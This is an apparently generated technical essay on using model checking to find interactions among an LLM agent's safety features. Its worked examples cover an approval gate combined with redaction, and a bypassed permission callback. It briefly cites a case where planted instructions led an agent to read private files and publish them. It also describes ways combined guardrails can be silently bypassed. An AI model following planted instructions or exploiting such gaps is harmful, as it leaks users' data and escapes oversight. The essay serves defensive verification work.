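# Model checking of interactions among composed safety features in LLM agent systems

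## Agents, their safety features and what model checking does

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an e-mail, and ordinary software carries them out. Developers add safety features to agents, such as filters for sensitive text, gates that require a person's approval, and limits on spending. Model checking is a method for deciding whether a finite model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed it in the early 1980s, and engineers have used it most on hardware designs. Applied to an agent, it could show whether several safety features still work when they all run at once.

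### The agent loop

The base system, an agent without any safety features, is a loop. Anthropic describes it in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software as its coding assistant, Claude Code. The software sends the model a prompt, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns text, tool requests, or both. The software runs the requested tools and adds the results to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a response with no tool requests. In Anthropic's example, a user wants some failing tests fixed. The model requests a test run on the first turn, and three tests fail. It reads two files on the second turn, edits one of them and reruns the tests on the third, and reports in plain text on the fourth that all the tests pass.

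The model only proposes actions, and nothing happens in the outside world until the software acts on a proposal. Most safety features run between these two steps. Google's *Announcing Genkit Middleware* introduces add-ons for the company's agent framework, which uses the same loop. Developers can attach code at three layers, to run once per pass through the loop, once per model call or once per tool execution.

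### The usual safety features

A safety feature can evaluate an action, change it, or keep state between steps, and some do more than one. A filter inspects text or an action and returns a verdict or an altered version. A controller keeps state and determines what happens next.

Filters run at several points in the agent's loop. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes input filters, which check the user's request, output filters, which check or redact the final answer, and tool filters, which check the arguments and results of a single tool. In a chain of agents that hand off work to each other, the input filter runs only for the first agent and the output filter only for the agent that writes the final answer. Developers can save time by running an input filter in parallel with the agent, but the agent may then start work before the filter finishes.

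LangChain, which publishes a widely used framework for building agents, offers a filter for personal data with four settings. The "block" setting raises an error, which makes the filter a feature that judges text. The other three make it a feature that changes text: "redact" replaces the data with a label, "mask" hides part of it, and "hash" replaces it with a fixed code. By default, the filter checks only what the user writes, and developers have to switch on the checks of tool results and the model's own messages.

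What can be proved about a filter depends on how it reaches its verdict. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call a filter neural if it relies on a trained model and symbolic if it applies explicit rules. LangChain's "auto mode" is neural: a second model estimates the probability that a tool call is risky or that the user never authorised it, and the software blocks the call at 0.5 or above. A neural filter makes bad actions rarer but cannot guarantee their absence, whereas a symbolic filter can do so for the requirements it covers. Across three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs, such as airline customer service, Hong and colleagues found that symbolic rules could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and that simple checks sufficed for 95% of those. This is encouraging for describing safety features as finite models, but the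 result is less informative about coding agents that can type any command into a shell.

Permission rules judge a tool call by its name and arguments. Claude Code checks each call against deny rules, then ask rules (which prompt the user), then allow rules. The first match decides, regardless of how specific the rules are, so a ban on all `aws` commands also blocks an `aws` command that another rule allows. Docker uses the same three lists for its agents but checks them in the order deny, allow, ask. If a developer allows every `git` command but wants to be asked before each `git push`, only Claude Code will ask. A fixed list of rules keeps no state, but the list becomes state once a user answers a prompt for a shell command with "don't ask again", because Claude Code then saves a new allow rule for future sessions.

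An approval gate is a controller whose verdict can be "hold". In OpenAI's version, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool and returns the saved state of the run. The application then approves or rejects the action and resumes from that state, possibly much later. LangChain's gate also needs somewhere to store the state. It pauses once per model turn unless the developer asks for a pause per call, so a single pause can cover several actions.

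Budget limits stop the agent when a counter reaches a cap. The Claude Agent SDK can cap both turns and dollars. It can add a response's cost to the total only after the response arrives, so, as Anthropic warns, spending can exceed the cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. If a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the turn count restarts for that message, but the dollar total carries over.

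Retry controllers run a failed action again. LangChain's controller makes up to two more attempts by default, with a growing pause before each. It counts attempts but does not check whether the action was a good idea. If a payment went through but its confirmation was lost, a retry can send the money a second time.

Memory and summarising components are an awkward case because developers add them to save space, not to prevent harm. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can take in at once, the Claude Agent SDK replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic says that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the software inserts again with every request. Such a component changes text and keeps state without judging anything. Any account of an agent's safety still has to include it, because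 the summary may omit an instruction like "never touch the production database" from the first message.

An agent's guardrail stack is the set of safety features that run together around it, along with the order in which they act. The order affects how the features behave. For example, LangChain tells developers to place the retry controller inside the component that turns a tool's error into a message for the model. If the retry controller were outside that component, it would receive the error as an ordinary message and would not retry. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) point out in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the place where it sits. A gateway that inspects requests to remote tools has no effect on a network connection that the agent's own code opens directly.

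### Transition systems and temporal logic

Exact reasoning about this behaviour requires a description that keeps only states and the steps between them. A transition system has a set of states S, a subset S₀ of initial states, a relation → that says which state can follow which, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. An agent with an approval gate might have the states *propose*, *held*, *running*, *observe* and *done*. From *propose* it can move to *held* or to *done*, since the model may request an action or finish. From *held* it can move to *running* if the person approves, return to *propose* if the person refuses, or stay in *held* if nobody answers. The relation lists which states could come next, without giving probabilities or reasons for the model's choice.

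A run is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in an initial state and follows → at each step. Runs are infinite by convention, so an agent that has finished repeats its last state.

Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science as a language for statements about runs. The logic adds four operators to the usual "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬).

| Operator | True of a run when | A property of an agent |
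|---|---|---|
| G p, "always" | p holds in every state | G ¬leaked: no unredacted card number ever leaves the system |
| F p, "eventually" | p holds now or in some later state | F done: the agent finishes |
| X p, "next" | p holds in the following state | G (denied → X ¬running): right after a denial, the action is not running |
| p U q, "until" | q holds at some point, and p in every state before it | ¬running U approved: the action does not run until a person approves it |

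Because it uses "until" (U), the formula in the last row requires that approval eventually comes. A run in which the person never approves and the action never executes therefore counts as a violation, even though nothing bad happened. The weaker formula (¬running U approved) ∨ G ¬running, where ∨ means "or", requires only that no action runs before approval.

Logic of this kind is linear, meaning that it evaluates a formula on one run at a time. A system satisfies the formula if every run does. The standard version is linear temporal logic (LTL). Branching logics, of which computation tree logic (CTL) is the best known, can also describe the choices open at a given state, using A for "on all continuations" and E for "on at least one". For the agent waiting at its gate, F done ("the agent eventually finishes") fails, because in one possible run nobody ever answers. The CTL formula AG EF done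 ("from every reachable state the agent can still finish") may well hold, because an answer would let the agent continue. LTL cannot express this property. PCTL extends CTL with probabilities.

### Safety and liveness

The two basic kinds of temporal property are safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A finite run can violate it, because once an agent has run an unapproved action, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Only an infinite run can violate F done, which requires the agent to finish eventually, because an agent that has run for any finite time may still finish. If a finite model violates a liveness property, at least one of the violating runs consists of a path into a cycle that repeats forever.

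"The agent stops within fifty turns" is a safety property, although it sounds like a liveness property, because a run that reaches a fifty-first turn violates it. "Until" as defined above combines a safety property, that the action does not run before approval, with a liveness property, that approval eventually comes. A gate that blocks every action satisfies any safety property about harmful actions, so an agent that does nothing can satisfy a specification that contains only safety properties.

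Writers on agents do not always follow this usage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property as any LTL, CTL or PCTL formula about an agent's plan, which includes much that a logician would call liveness. It also treats a plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluates formulas on finite traces, so F done is false as soon as the plan ends without success. Finite traces suit a plan written out in advance better than a loop that might never stop.

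### What a model checker does

A model checker takes a transition system and a temporal property. It starts from the initial states and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. It returns either "holds" or a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the property.

Suppose the dollar cap described above is 10 units, each response costs 1, 2 or 3 units, and the software stops if the total is 10 or more after a response. The total can then take 13 values, from 0 to 12, so the property G (spend ≤ 10) fails. One shortest counterexample is four responses at 3 units each, which bring the total to 3, 6, 9 and then 12. The weaker property G (spend ≤ 12) holds because the software never starts another response with more than 9 units spent.

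A passing test covers only one sequence of responses. A developer who tested this limit with responses that all cost 1 unit, or all cost 2 units, would see the agent stop at exactly 10. The three possible prices allow 653 different sequences before the agent stops, and the search over 13 states covers them all because many sequences pass through the same totals.

Testing also has an advantage over model checking, because a test exercises the real code and the real language model. When a model checker reports that a property "holds", the result is about the transition system. The bound of 12, for example, is wrong for any deployment with helper agents, because the toy model leaves out their spending. The model also has to be finite, since no algorithm can settle such questions for arbitrary programs. Even a finite model may be too large to search, because the number of states tends to grow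 exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion.

Four tools come up most often:

- SPIN checks models of concurrent and distributed software, usually against LTL properties.
- NuSMV is symbolic: it represents whole sets of states as logical formulas, which saves listing them one by one.
- TLC checks specifications in TLA+, a language that Leslie Lamport designed for describing concurrent systems.
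- PRISM handles systems whose steps have probabilities, and can compute, say, the chance that a run ends in a leak.

A model checker could check any of the features above on its own, though many are simple enough that a careful reading of the code would do. Features that work alone can still fail when combined in one agent. Anthropic documents a case in its Agent SDK, which takes each tool call through six steps in order: the developer's hooks (code that runs before a tool does), deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and a callback, which is a function where the developer can write any check. Suppose the callback refuses e-mail to outside addresses, and works when it is the only feature installed. If somebody then adds an allow rule for the e-mail tool to reduce prompts, the rule works as described and approves the call at the fifth step, so the callback never runs. Anthropic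 describes checks placed in the callback as "silently bypassed" in this case.

The TypeScript version of the SDK prints a warning for some configurations of this sort, but its check misses allow rules that come from settings files. Someone also had to know about that pair of features to write the warning. Researchers use the term "feature interaction" for cases where features that each keep their properties alone violate one of those properties when combined. Checking each feature alone therefore doesn't establish that the whole stack keeps those properties. A stack of eight features has 28 pairs to check, not counting groups of three or the different orders in which the features can act.

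## What counts as a feature interaction

Anthropic's allow rule and bypassed callback are clearly a feature interaction. Many other pairs are less clear, and researchers have used at least three definitions that classify them differently. The choice of definition determines what the model checker searches for and what someone has to write down beforehand.

### Three definitions

The broadest definition comes from Joanne Atlee and her colleagues, who studied telephone services. *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions* (Braithwaite and Atlee, 1994) defines a feature interaction as one feature affecting the behaviour of another. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) says more precisely that features f and g interact if f behaves differently when g is present than when g is absent. Under this changed-behaviour definition, a program can look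 for interactions directly, without anyone having to state what the features are for.

Almost everything qualifies as a feature interaction. Au and Atlee acknowledge that "features by definition interact", because people add a feature in order to change what a system does. In one of their tests, one service shows the caller's number and another hides it. Their method correctly detects an interaction, but the result is of little use because the second service is meant to defeat the first. In a guardrail stack, a redaction filter changes the text that later filters read, so it would interact with all of them. Au and Atlee therefore want tools both to confirm the interactions that designers specified and to find those they didn't, which still requires a specification.

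In *Feature Specification and Automated Conflict Detection*, Felty and Namjoshi define two features as conflicting if their specifications are inconsistent, given some axioms about the underlying system.

Call waiting and call forwarding show how much work the axioms do. Call waiting lets a person who is already on the phone take a second call. Call forwarding, in one common version, sends a call to another number when the line is busy. If Ann rings Ben while he is talking, call waiting should connect her to Ben and call forwarding should send her to Carol. In a simplified form, close to an example that Felty and Namjoshi use, the specifications are:

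- G (calls → F (connected ∨ hangs_up)): whenever Ann calls Ben, she eventually gets through to him or hangs up.
- G (calls → F (forwarded ∨ hangs_up)): whenever Ann calls Ben, the system eventually forwards her call to Carol or she hangs up.

These two formulas look contradictory, but Felty and Namjoshi needed four formulations of conflict to show that they are. The simplest, that no run satisfies both formulas, fails because a run in which Ann never calls satisfies both. They then considered only runs in which both features become active together infinitely often, but such a run could still connect Ann to Ben and later forward the same call. They added an axiom against doing both to one call, but this still allowed runs in which Ann hangs up every time before either feature takes effect. The final version also excludes runs in which the caller gives up while a feature is pending, which leaves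 no runs, so the features conflict.

The method can miss a conflict if the axioms are incomplete. Felty and Namjoshi added a feature that turns away anonymous callers with a recorded announcement, which the telephone standards say conflicts with call forwarding. Their tool at first found no conflict because no axiom yet ruled out forwarding a call and playing the announcement to the caller at the same time. They therefore treat a "no conflict" result as inconclusive. But the method needs only formulas, so designers can use it before anyone has built the features.

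*Feature integration using a feature construct* (Plath and Ryan, 2001) takes a third approach, comparing whole systems. Here B is the base system, B + f is the base system with feature f added, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Under the broken-property definition, f₁ and f₂ interact if B + f₁ ⊨ p₁ and B + f₂ ⊨ p₂, but B + f₁ + f₂ violates p₁ or p₂. *Feature Interactions* (Atlee, 2013) gives the same formula for any number of features.

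On Ben's line, each feature satisfies its own property when installed alone. With both installed, the feature that is first notified that the line is busy handles the call, and the other feature's property fails. Braithwaite and Atlee arrange features in a stack above the basic call, and the top feature receives each incoming event first. Ann therefore never reaches Carol if call waiting is on top, and Ben is never told about Ann's call if call forwarding is.

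It helps to sort the failures by which property breaks, and to treat dependence on order as a class of its own:

| What goes wrong | Formally | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The feature added second breaks a property of the first | B + f₁ ⊨ p₁, but B + f₁ + f₂ ⊭ p₁ | Forwarding, added to an e-mail client with encryption, sends a secret message in plain text |
| The feature added first breaks a property of the second | B + f₂ ⊨ p₂, but B + f₁ + f₂ ⊭ p₂ | A signature checker, added to a client with encryption, cannot read the text it has to check |
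| A property of the base system survives each feature alone but not both | B, B + f₁ and B + f₂ ⊨ q, but B + f₁ + f₂ ⊭ q | An office phone forwards to a mobility service, which forwards back to the office, so the call never ends up anywhere |
| The order of adding decides | B + f₁ + f₂ ⊨ q, but B + f₂ + f₁ ⊭ q | A retry controller works inside the component that turns errors into messages, but not outside it |

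The broken-property definition suits a model checker best. Each entry in the middle column is a set of yes-or-no questions about transition systems. But using this definition requires modeling the base system and every feature.

### How features override the base system

Adding a feature can break a property the system already had. This would rarely happen if features could only remove steps. Every run of B + f would then also be a run of B, so any linear property true of all runs of B would still hold, provided that the system never got stuck with no step left to take. Developers could then add several such features without rechecking the old linear properties.

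Telephone features do more than remove steps. Braithwaite and Atlee describe two ways a feature can alter the basic call. It can send signals on behalf of the user or the network, or it can intercept a step and substitute a different one. For example, when Ann calls Ben and his line is busy, the basic call would enter an exception state and Ann would get a busy signal. Call waiting intercepts that step and, if the equipment can support a second call, substitutes the step that the basic call takes when the line is free. The property "a caller who reaches a busy line gets a busy signal" then no longer holds. Au and Atlee point out that this also interferes with automatic callback, which rings the caller when a busy line becomes free, because automatic callback depends on the missing busy signal.

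In program code, overriding can mean that a feature replaces an existing function. Apel, von Rhein and colleagues (2013), in *Feature-interaction detection based on feature-based specifications*, describe an e-mail client in which the encryption feature replaces the base client's function for outgoing mail, and the forwarding feature replaces its function for incoming mail. Each new function can call the one it replaced but does not have to. They also discuss a lift model by Plath and Ryan, in which the basic lift never changes direction while there are calls ahead of it. A feature that gives the top floor priority intentionally breaks this property, without involving any other feature.

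Among an agent's safety features, a filter that only blocks actions comes closest to purely restricting the base system's runs, but its error message may lead the model to try something it would not have tried in the base system. Retry controllers and filters that rewrite actions create new runs directly.

### Encryption and forwarding in e-mail

The example that Apel and colleagues build on comes from *Fundamental Nonmodularity in Electronic Mail* (Hall, 2005) and is based on experience with real systems at AT&T. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and Bob's client automatically forwards his mail to Dan. If Bob doesn't have Dan's key, the client forwards the message in plain text, because the forwarding code doesn't check whether the message arrived encrypted.

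Encryption and forwarding interact under the broken-property definition. In a client with encryption but no forwarding, a message that arrives encrypted never leaves in plain text, because the client doesn't send it on. Once forwarding is added, one run violates this property. A model checker finds that run by trying both possibilities for whether the message is encrypted and whether Bob has Dan's key.

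Under Felty and Namjoshi's final definition, this example is not a conflict. The definition requires every relevant run to break some property, and in the runs where Bob has Dan's key, his client can encrypt the message again and satisfy both specifications. Felty and Namjoshi first considered a stricter definition, under which two features conflict if no program could implement both in every environment. The example meets that definition because no program can both forward the message and protect it without the key. They abandoned the stricter definition because the computation is infeasible in practice. This is a real limitation for safety features, because many of the failures that developers worry about occur only in unlucky circumstances, such as a missing key, and the final definition excludes them.

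### Cases that divide the definitions

Some interactions are intentional. Zave (1999) complains in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* that most of the literature treats all interactions as bad. In her example, each service for busy lines has a priority, and only the highest-priority service that applies will act. If call waiting outranks call forwarding and Ann calls while Ben's line is busy, the system notifies Ben instead of forwarding the call, which violates call forwarding's specification. All three definitions count this as an interaction, although the designers intended it. They could remove the contradiction by changing the specification to "forward when the line is busy and call waiting does not apply", but then whoever writes call forwarding would have to know about call waiting, which the priorities were meant to avoid. Claude Code's deny rules override its allow rules in much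 the same way.

No formula can determine which interactions people want. Zave describes a worker who forwards her calls to a colleague, who forwards his to a third phone. Her calls should reach the third phone if the colleague is her secretary and is sitting at it, but not if he is on holiday and she is borrowing his office.

A combination can also be stricter than either feature alone. Suppose Bob's client refuses to forward any message it cannot encrypt. Nothing leaks, but Dan never gets the message. This is an interaction under the changed-behaviour definition, but under the broken-property definition it is one only if someone specified the liveness property that incoming messages eventually reach Dan.

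Features can interact through the outside world even if they share no variables. Apel and colleagues cite a building with fire control, which turns on sprinklers when it detects a fire, and flood control, which shuts off the water when it detects water on the floor. Each works on its own, but when both are active, flood control cuts off the sprinklers and the building burns down. Atlee gives a similar example from cars, in which traction control brakes the slipping wheels on a slippery road while cruise control raises engine power to hold the speed.

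A model that contains only the two building controllers would show nothing wrong. The contradiction definition needs an axiom that sprinklers wet the floor, and the broken-property definition needs a base system that includes the floor. In an agent, the language model can connect safety features the way the floor connects the controllers. A filter that shortens a tool's output may lead the language model to request a different action, and the next safety feature then has to check an action that nobody tested it on.

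The hardest case is a property that nobody wrote down. Zave describes a man who corresponds with a woman through a remailer, which hides his address. He goes on holiday and turns on automatic replies, and the reply to her next message goes out from his real address. The remailer and the automatic reply both did what their specifications required. Under either the contradiction definition or the broken-property definition, a tool can detect the interaction only if somebody wrote "she never learns his address". Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *WIFI*, quote a textbook definition that would cover the case, which refers to behaviour that "cannot be easily deduced" from the individual features. That may be the most accurate description of the problem, but what counts as easy depends on who is doing the deducing, and a model checker can't test for it.

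Developers can reduce the risk by writing properties about what leaves the system. Apel and colleagues state the encryption property in terms of the base client's outgoing mail, requiring that a message that arrived encrypted also leave encrypted. The developer of the encryption feature could write this without knowing about forwarding. In the ten systems they studied, properties of this sort exposed 24 of the 32 known interactions. The signature checker in the table is one of the exceptions, because its property has to mention whether a message is readable, a concept from the encryption feature. For an agent, the analogous property would require that no unredacted card number leaves the system, which is stronger than requiring that the redaction filter has run.

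### Defects and harmful sequences of tool calls

A failure that appears with several features switched on may not be an interaction. Böhm and colleagues show a small graph program in which a test fails with two optional features selected. They class the failure as "no interaction at all" because the cause is a wrong comparison in the base code. The broken-property definition gives a routine way to check. If B + f₁ already violates p₁, the fault lies in f₁ or in the base system. For example, a redaction filter that doesn't recognise some card numbers is defective in every stack, and rearranging the stack will not repair it. If B + f₁ satisfies p₁ and only the combination violates it, the features interact.

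Agents can also do harm through a series of individually harmless tool calls. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. If the base system includes the agent's tools, it violates the property without any safety feature, and the remedy is to add one. If the base system is a model without tools and each tool counts as a feature, the leak is a feature interaction, because neither the reading tool nor the publishing tool can leak the files alone, but the two together can, as in the third row of the table.

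Doshi and colleagues take this broader view. They cite the research on feature interactions and argue that risk in agents comes less from single tool calls than from how tools, data flows and contexts combine. In their example, a calendar agent can call `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and e-mails the user's colleagues, disclosing the appointment.

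To anticipate such failures, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method used in aviation. Developers list the people affected, what those people value, the corresponding losses, and the behaviour that could cause them. For the calendar agent, this yields the rules that no e-mail may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient, and that an e-mail to every attendee must directly follow each update. Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers: a blocklist of forbidden flows, a "mustlist" of required ones, an allowlist of flows that need no confirmation, and a tier in which the user decides. Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply the rules. To identify private data, this software needs more information about the tools, so they also propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting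 agents to tools. Tools would have to carry labels for their capabilities, the confidentiality of their data and the trustworthiness of their output.

They tested the idea on a model written in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every trace up to a set bound. The analyser quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The rules still allowed harmless traces, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants. This is good evidence that the design is coherent, but little evidence about longer traces, and they had not yet built the software to enforce the rules.

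Rules can also collide. Doshi and colleagues mention, as one conservative option among several, blocking `send_email` after `list_events` so that no event details can end up in an e-mail. But the mustlist requires `send_email` after every `update_event`, so an agent that lists the events to find a clash and then moves a meeting cannot obey both rules. Doshi and colleagues do not suggest combining the block with the notification rule. If a developer did, the two rules would interact under all three definitions without leaking anything, because the agent would move the meeting and the attendees would not be notified.

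## How a base system with added features is searched exhaustively

To apply the broken-property definition, an engineer needs B, B + f₁, B + f₂ and B + f₁ + f₂ as transition systems. Drawing each by hand would be slow and error-prone. Plath and Ryan therefore designed a language, the feature construct, in which the engineer writes the base system once and each feature once, as a change to the base. A program produces the combinations, a model checker searches each one, and the engineer reads any counterexamples.

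### Writing the base system

The construct extends the input language of SMV, the predecessor of NuSMV. Classen, Cordy and colleagues (2014) explain it in *Formal semantics, modular specification, and symbolic verification of product-line behaviour* with a small controller that handles requests. The model's two variables are `request`, which is true or false, and `state`, which is idle or busy. Each combination of values is one state of the transition system, so there are four states.

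The steps come from rules that give a variable's next value in terms of the current values. The controller starts idle. If it is idle and there is a request, it is busy in the next state. Otherwise, it may be idle or busy in the next state, and the model checker tries both. All the rules take effect at the same time.

No rule governs `request`, so it can take either value at every step. The modeling language uses variables like this to represent an environment about which the engineer assumes nothing. In a model of an agent, such a variable can represent the language model's choice of action.

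The model checker searches the model as written, which may differ from what the engineer intended. "Every other case" includes an idle controller with no request, so the controller can become busy without one. This happens to be harmless for the property that Classen and colleagues check, but it's easy to miss.

### Writing a feature as a change

A feature has three parts. REQUIRE lists the variables that the base system or an earlier feature must supply. INTRODUCE adds new variables, and can also add properties to check. CHANGE alters the treatment of existing variables, in one of two ways:

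- IMPOSE replaces the rule for a variable's initial or next value, either always or only under a stated condition.
- TREAT leaves the variable alone but changes the value that other rules read from it.

A redaction filter would be an IMPOSE if it rewrote the draft, and a TREAT if it left the draft intact and gave the other components a masked copy.

Classen and colleagues add a feature called "sleep" to the controller. It requires `state`, introduces a true-or-false switch `sleep` with no rule of its own, and imposes that a sleeping, idle controller stays idle. The composition program puts the new rule in front of the old ones, and the first rule that applies decides:

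1. If `sleep` is on and the controller is idle, it stays idle.
2. If the controller is idle and there is a request, it becomes busy.
3. Otherwise it may be idle or busy.

The result has eight states and is still an ordinary SMV model, so it can serve as the base for the next feature. The controller on its own satisfies the property "after every request, the controller is eventually busy", but adding sleep breaks it. Sleep intentionally overrides the base system, as does the lift feature that gives priority to the top floor.

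### Composing in a stated order

If another feature later imposes a rule on `state`, that rule goes to the front of the list and can override sleep. Features that look unrelated often interfere in this way. Hay and Atlee (2000), in *Composing Features and Resolving Interactions*, attribute this to their overriding and extending the same basic service.

Zimmer and Atlee give a telephone example in *Ordering Features by Category*. Voice Mail offers to record a message, and Return Call stores the caller's number so the subscriber can call back. If Return Call reacts first, it stores the number and Voice Mail then takes the call. If Voice Mail reacts first, the caller can leave a message but Return Call never stores the number.

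An engineer therefore has to specify the order of the features before composing them. If every order counts as a different system, eight optional features give 109,601 possible systems, compared with 256 if only the choice of features matters. Classen and colleagues avoid the larger number by assuming that the model comes with one fixed order. That assumption is reasonable for a manufacturer who has already chosen an order, but less reasonable for a guardrail stack, where the order itself may be the mistake.

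### An example with approval and redaction

Suppose an agent drafts a message, which is either secret or clean, and then sends it. A developer adds two safety features. Approval (A) holds the draft until a person answers. If the person approves, A records the approved text and passes the draft on. If the person refuses, A deletes the draft and stops the run. Redaction (R) turns a secret text into a clean one, leaves a clean text alone, and passes the draft on. Each feature has one property:

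- p_A = G (sent → text = record): the agent sends only the text that the person approved.
- p_R = G ¬(sent ∧ text = secret): the agent never sends secret text.

Three variables are enough to describe the system's state. The message's position is start, at A, at R, ready, sent or stopped. The message's text and the record of what the person approved can each be none, secret or clean. That makes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, but a run can reach only a few of them.

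The base system alone reaches five states: the start, a secret draft ready, a clean draft ready, a secret message sent, and a clean message sent. With only A added, the system reaches eight states and satisfies p_A, because nothing alters the text after the person approves it. The person may approve a secret, but A isn't meant to prevent that. With only R added, the system reaches five states and satisfies p_R, because every draft is clean by the time it is ready.

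When both features run and A acts first, the reachable states are:

| State | Position | Text | Record | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | none | 1, 2 |
| 1 | at A | secret | none | 1 (no answer yet), 3, 4 |
| 2 | at A | clean | none | 2 (no answer yet), 4, 5 |
| 3 | at R | secret | secret | 6 |
| 4 | stopped | none | none | 4 |
| 5 | at R | clean | clean | 7 |
| 6 | ready | clean | secret | 8 |
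| 7 | ready | clean | clean | 9 |
| 8 | sent | clean | secret | 8 |
| 9 | sent | clean | clean | 9 |

There are ten states: one at the start, two at A, two at R, two ready, two sent, and one stopped. The count depends on what the engineer chooses to store. If A did not delete a refused draft, there would be two stopped states instead of one.

### Breadth-first search

Bhaduri and Ramesh (2008), in *Model Checking of Statechart Models Survey and Research Directions*, call a search explicit if it visits states one at a time. Such a search can be breadth-first or depth-first. A breadth-first search keeps a queue of states whose next steps it has not yet followed, and it records which state led to each state it finds.

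The search begins with state 0 in the queue. Following the steps from 0 gives states 1 and 2. State 1 leads to 3 and 4, and state 2 adds 5. State 3 leads to 6, state 4 only to itself, and state 5 to 7. State 6 then leads to 8, where the message sent is clean but the record says secret, so p_A fails. The notes lead back from 8 through 6, 3 and 1 to 0. Read forwards, they give a counterexample of four steps:

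1. The agent drafts a secret text.
2. The person approves it, and A records "secret".
3. R turns the text into a clean one.
4. The agent sends the clean text, which nobody approved.

Nothing leaks in this order, so p_R holds. But the person approved an invoice that included a bank account number, and the invoice that was sent lacks it. They may not find out until the customer complains. This is a feature interaction under the broken-property definition, because A satisfies p_A on its own but the combination does not.

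No shorter counterexample exists, because a breadth-first search finds all states a given number of steps from the start before any state farther away. If the agent could reach a violation in three steps, the search would have found it before reaching state 8.

A depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before trying another. It is as thorough as a breadth-first search, but its counterexamples can be longer. In the earlier example of a budget of 10 units with responses that use 1, 2 or 3 units, a depth-first search that always tries the smallest response first would use 1 unit nine times and then 2 units, giving a counterexample of ten responses, while a breadth-first search finds one of four responses. Shorter counterexamples are easier for people to read. In the four steps above, the text changes only once after approval, at step 3, so the developer knows where to look.

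The search can stop at the first violation, but it must visit every reachable state to report that a property holds. It found the violation of p_A after visiting nine of the ten states. To establish p_R, it must also visit state 9 and then find no new states.

This kind of search needs a property that each state satisfies or violates by itself. The approval property compares the message sent now with the text approved earlier, so it depends on the past, and the `record` variable makes that past available in the current state. Apel, Speidel and colleagues (2011), in *Feature-Aware Verification*, do the same for the e-mail client with encryption and forwarding. Their encryption specification adds a field to each message that stores whether the message arrived encrypted, and only the specification can read this field. If a message that arrived encrypted leaves in plain text, the program enters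 an error state, so the model checker only has to search for a path to that state. Apel and colleagues require that such specifications have no side effects, because a specification with side effects could change the behaviour under test.

### Two repairs

One repair is to let R act before A. The reachable states are then:

| State | Position | Text | Record | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
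| 0 | start | none | none | 1, 2 |
| 1 | at R | secret | none | 3 |
| 2 | at R | clean | none | 3 |
| 3 | at A | clean | none | 3 (no answer yet), 4, 5 |
| 4 | stopped | none | none | 4 |
| 5 | ready | clean | clean | 6 |
| 6 | sent | clean | clean | 6 |

There are seven states: one at the start, two at R, and one each at A, stopped, ready and sent. The message has been sent only in state 6, which satisfies both properties.

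If the developer still wants a person to see the original draft, the other repair keeps A first but erases the record and sends the draft back to A whenever R has changed it. State 3 in the table of ten then leads to state 2 instead of state 6. No run can reach states 6 and 8 any more, so eight states remain, and both properties hold. The person has to answer twice about a secret draft. The draft returns at most once, because R does not change text that is already clean.

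R must erase the old record. If R left it in place and A let through any draft that already had a record, the redacted draft would pass A and R a second time and go out with the record still at "secret". The original failure would recur, now with a six-step counterexample.

| System | Reachable states | p_A: sends only approved text | p_R: never sends secret text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | 5 | fails, as nobody approves anything | fails |
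| A only | 8 | holds | fails |
| R only | 5 | fails, as nobody approves anything | holds |
| A before R | 10 | fails | holds |
| R before A | 7 | holds | holds |
| A before R, with return to A | 8 | holds | holds |

The model has only two values for text and treats all clean texts as equal. It therefore could not detect a filter that changed one clean message into a different clean message after approval.

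### Büchi automata and accepting cycles

For a liveness property such as F (sent ∨ stopped), which means "the run eventually ends", the search must look for an infinite run that violates the property instead of a bad state. Tools such as SPIN do this with a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run one state at a time and accepts the run if the machine passes through one of its accepting states infinitely often.

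The method has four steps:

1. Negate the property. Here the negation is G ¬(sent ∨ stopped), "the run never ends".
2. Build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the negation, which are the violations of the original property.
3. Form the product of the system and the automaton. Each product state is a pair of a system state and an automaton state, and a step exists only if both can take it.
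4. Search the product for a cycle that a run can reach from the start and that contains an accepting state.

Finding such a cycle is enough because the product is finite. A run that visits accepting pairs infinitely often must visit one of them twice, and the steps between the two visits form a cycle. Conversely, a run that enters such a cycle and repeats it forever is a violation. A common way to find one is a nested depth-first search, in which an outer search finds the accepting pairs and an inner search tests whether each can reach itself again.

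The automaton for "the run never ends" has one state, which is accepting, and reads only system states in which the message is neither sent nor stopped. Its product with the ten-state system has seven pairs, because states 4, 8 and 9 drop out. The product contains two cycles, in which states 1 and 2 each step to themselves. One counterexample is therefore a run in which the agent drafts a secret message and waits forever for an answer. If the engineer assumes that the person eventually answers, these cycles no longer count as violations, and no others remain. Loops that the features create between themselves are harder to rule out by assumption, and come up later among the combinations that stop an agent from finishing.

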